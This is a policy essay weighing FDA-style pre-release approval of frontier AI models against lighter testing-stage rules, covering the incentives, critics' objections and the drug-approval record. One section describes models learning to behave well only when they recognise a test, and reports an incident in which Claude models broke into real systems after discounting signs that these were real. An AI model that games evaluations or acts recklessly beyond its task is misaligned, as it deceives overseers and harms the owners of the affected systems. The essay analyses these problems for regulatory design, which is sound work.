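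Some Democrats would regulate AI more strictly than the FDA regulates drugs. The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that issues permits to work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could change the definition as technology improved. The permit is closer to an IND than to drug approval because it is needed to begin work, but an IND covers only tests on people, not laboratory research. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

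### Why supporters want a veto

A company acting in its own interest may reasonably skip a test that everyone else would want. Suppose it thinks a new product has a 70% chance of being safe. The company would earn $100 million from a safe product and lose $50 million, a loss limited by liability caps, on a dangerous one. A test that would settle the question costs $20 million. If the company skips the test, it can expect to make $55 million (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50). If it runs the test and releases the product only if it is safe, it can expect $50 million (0.7 × 100 − 20).

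The company will skip the test, even if a dangerous product would do $300 million of harm to other people. If a regulator requires the test before release, the company will run it, because it still expects a profit. In this invented example, the rule costs the company $5 million and spares other people an expected $90 million of harm.

Carpenter and Ezell say that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would gather on its own. They add that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments beforehand, and only a small part from the agency's decision. The benefit comes from the same experiments, so a cheaper system that dropped them would lose most of its value.

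Needing approval for future products also gives a company a reason to behave well. Drug companies make most of their money from newer drugs, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company needs the regulator to trust its next application. This incentive could be stronger in AI, where a leading company may need approval several times a year. But it works well only if officials reward good evidence, because companies will offer political loyalty instead if that is what officials reward.

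The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote a memo after a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. The institute considers the information that companies have to produce one of the main benefits of an approval process. Drug companies were once about as secretive as AI companies are now, and the FDA's demands made them do research that doctors and outside scientists could use. The agency also publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's.

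AI Now would make AI companies show that their products are effective as well as safe, because nobody can weigh a product's risks against benefits that haven't been measured. Showing effectiveness is hard for general-purpose models because their makers seldom make claims specific enough to test, whereas a drug company says what its drug treats.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions in late 2026

Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that the conditions for approval regulation might not yet exist in AI but could develop. Some of these conditions have since become easier to meet.

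The companies to be regulated are now fairly easy to identify. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the August meeting in the White House, and together they make up much of the American frontier industry. If they had to, AI companies could build departments to deal with a regulator full time, as drug companies have for the FDA. But after a model is released, another company may add tools and permissions to it without understanding how it works as well as the original developer does.

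Identifying the product is harder because AI products keep changing, and regulators would have to decide when two versions count as the same one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differed mainly in their safeguards. A single approval for both would ignore that difference, but requiring separate approvals might mean a new review every time a company adjusted a filter. The category of frontier models also changes. The Center for American Progress describes a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced, so a model could need approval one year and no longer count as a frontier model the next.

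Regulators can measure some of the risk. The order's classified tests could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in hacking. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this scaffolding for a mandatory system. But a test of ability doesn't measure how likely someone is to use that ability to do harm. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial regulators' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

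Outsiders still can't easily see whether a company has tested a model, or how often. Hospitals, doctors and ethics committees know when a drug trial is under way, but an AI company can run a test on its own computers, dislike the result and try again. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and the runs are independent, a company that runs it four times on such a model has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one pass to show the regulator.

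Government testers could avoid this problem by running the tests themselves, but they would need enough staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The government's AI testing centre has about 30 people, by Rasser's count.

Enforcement may have become harder. Training a leading model takes large data centres, so the companies that own them could notice an unapproved project. But later developers may be able to build an equally capable model with less computing power, and foreign developers may ignore American rules. The August framework also leaves out open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. A developer could therefore avoid review by publishing a model's weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

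Competition between countries doesn't always weaken standards, though. Drug regulation was once looser in Europe than in the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American standards.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug approval took decades to develop. The 1906 food and drug law let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. The law began to require approval before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could learn in the same way from reporting rules and voluntary tests. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if regulators go slowly, the worst harms might happen before stricter rules are in place and be hard to recover from.

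### Approving applications instead of models

AI Now thinks FDA-style rules suit applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator can assess whether a prescription-renewal chatbot renews the right prescriptions, because the task is limited and doctors can check the answers. But a regulator can't list in advance everything that might go wrong with a model people use for millions of purposes. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for general models. It would still require developers to document those models, because companies that build on them need the information to test their own products.

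This seems right for most agent failures, which depend heavily on the tools and permissions added to the model. But the danger behind Hassett's remark was a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and an attacker with direct access to such a model doesn't need an approved application. Regulators could therefore examine the model for hacking ability and each agent built on it for everyday mistakes.

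AI Now also warns that the people who use an AI system are often not the people it affects. For example, an employer buys hiring software, but job applicants bear the consequences of its errors. An approval system that measured only buyers' satisfaction would miss the effects on those applicants.

### When a model behaves differently in a test

Drug approval depends on the product behaving in the trial as it will in ordinary use. Patients may take their pills more reliably in a trial, but the pill itself doesn't change. Carpenter and Ezell warned that training might encourage an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use. Developers reward good behaviour in situations they have constructed, and a model may be able to distinguish these from real work. It could then learn to behave well only when it recognises such a situation.

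Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests were running. Engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

Larger tests wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 will make that measurement more precise, but it will still be a tenth of the true rate.

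Models can also mistake real life for a test. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The incidents don't prove that the models would have held back if they had known the systems were real. But if a model is more reckless when it believes nothing is real, some tests will make it look more dangerous than it is, while others could make it look safer.

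Testers can make tests more like real work, or study the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also watch what it does for a small number of real users. Approval before release has to rely mostly on staged tests, so it is more vulnerable to models recognising tests than a monitored preview.

### What the critics expect

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on the technology lawyer Neil Chilson's blog, makes the most detailed argument about delay. According to the essay, the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers killed thousands of people a year. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them when an approved drug kills someone but rarely blame them for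 the patients who die waiting, whom the essay calls an "invisible graveyard".

This bias is real, and it would probably affect an AI regulator too. A model that finds software flaws or speeds up drug research could have done a lot of good in the months it spent waiting for approval. The cost of tests can also stop a good product from being released at all. If the test in the earlier example cost $80 million instead of $20 million, the company would expect to lose $10 million and abandon a product that was probably safe.

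The essay is less convincing when it compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model may last. The figure for drugs starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. The length of a review matters more than whether there is one. A 30-day review would take up about 8% of the life of a model that lasted a year, while a six-month review would take up half.

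The essay also mentions the 1988 protest in which more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists demanded experimental treatments from the FDA. They wanted access before approval, which some patients now get through expanded access. Their case is an argument for a good testing stage at least as much as it is one against approval.

Critics also expect large companies to capture the system. Big firms can afford lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups and university laboratories often can't. AI Now, which has very different politics, shares part of this worry, noting that drug companies' fees pay for the FDA's reviews and that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies. The August framework has already given large companies an advantage, because they saw its terms while smaller laboratories did not. But Axios reported that many companies with less advanced models will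 probably not have to go through the review, so they may avoid much of the burden.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that officials with power over AI releases will use it to punish companies they dislike. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the present informal system worse in some ways, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Cato wants Congress to limit restrictions by law to significant risks and give companies a way to challenge the restrictions. The Center for American Progress, on the left, wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The two groups want quite similar safeguards, although Cato opposes regulation in general and the Center opposes this administration.

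Their concern about independence has some support. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but a regulator whose testers answer informally to politicians would struggle to prove that its results hadn't been changed.

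The last objection concerns free speech. AI models produce text and images, and American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before publication. Chilson argues in a blog post that drug-style approval looks like unconstitutional prior restraint. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political output as a condition of release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The objection is stronger for a chatbot's answers than for an agent's actions, because a rule about when an agent may transfer money, for example, has little to do with expressing opinions.

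### The record of drug approval

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that patients had lost more from going without them than they had gained from avoiding bad ones.

Economists have argued about the result ever since. The number of new drugs might have fallen anyway if chemists had already found the easier ones. A disaster that a law prevented is also hard to value, since nobody knows how many drugs like thalidomide would otherwise have reached the market. A fair account has to include both the delay to propranolol and the refusal of thalidomide, which came from the same kind of caution in the same decade.

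Approval also leaves many safety problems undiscovered. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or an FDA safety communication. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. Trials miss rare harms, so later warnings are partly a sign that monitoring works. Safety events were more common among products the FDA approved close to its review deadline. A fixed 30-day review of AI models might create similar pressure to finish.

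Drug companies often don't complete the studies they promise to run after approval to find later problems. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to further research. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 and submitted another eight for review, which left 51, or 60%, unfinished. AI Now likewise describes how a regulator loses power over a company once its product is on sale. Before approval, the company needs the regulator's permission to earn anything from the product, but afterwards the regulator has to threaten a product that people already rely on.

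An AI regulator that approved a model and then relied on the company to finish promised studies could expect similar results. It might do better to approve each expansion separately, so that the company always needed its approval for the next one. California does this with self-driving cars.

### Which objections apply to the testing stage

Rules for the testing stage would require a company to limit early use, record harms and set conditions for stopping, but would not require a regulator to declare the product safe. Most arguments about approval apply differently to these rules.

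| Issue | Approval before release | Rules for the testing stage |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Customers wait for the regulator's decision | Some customers use the product while the company collects evidence |
| Advantage for large companies | Every applicant must pay for full testing | Duties can grow with the number of users, so a small pilot stays cheap |
| Political favouritism | Officials can block a disfavoured company | Officials have less power, unless they can halt a preview without giving reasons |
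| Free speech | Possible prior restraint | Reporting duties don't block release, but companies may object to compulsory disclosure, and a cap on users could raise the same question |
| Models that recognise tests | The decision depends mainly on staged tests | Evidence also comes from real use |
| Unfinished studies | The regulator loses much of its power after approval | Each expansion can depend on the results of the last |

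Several of these rules would not need a new agency. AI Now argues that compulsory records would help outside auditors and help existing enforcement agencies investigate companies. Chilson's blog opposes approval but supports voluntary tests, common standards, information-sharing and a rapid response to specific threats. A shared definition of a serious agent failure would fit that list, but not a legal duty to report one.

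Without a veto, though, something else has to make companies comply. In medicine, insurers can refuse to pay for a drug and doctors can refuse to prescribe it, which AI Now calls a second line of defence. Large customers could likewise refuse to buy an agent whose developer won't publish its rate of serious failures. Individual subscribers have much less bargaining power, so they would probably depend on a law with penalties.

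Testing-stage rules are also weak protection against a model like Mythos. A cap of 1,000 users limits the harm from an agent's ordinary mistakes, but one malicious user among the 1,000 could attack systems that belong to millions of people. The case for requiring permission before release is therefore strongest for models that could help a few people do great harm. For an agent that books trains and sorts email, a company can learn more from a small, closely watched release, without waiting for anyone to settle the argument about an FDA for AI.
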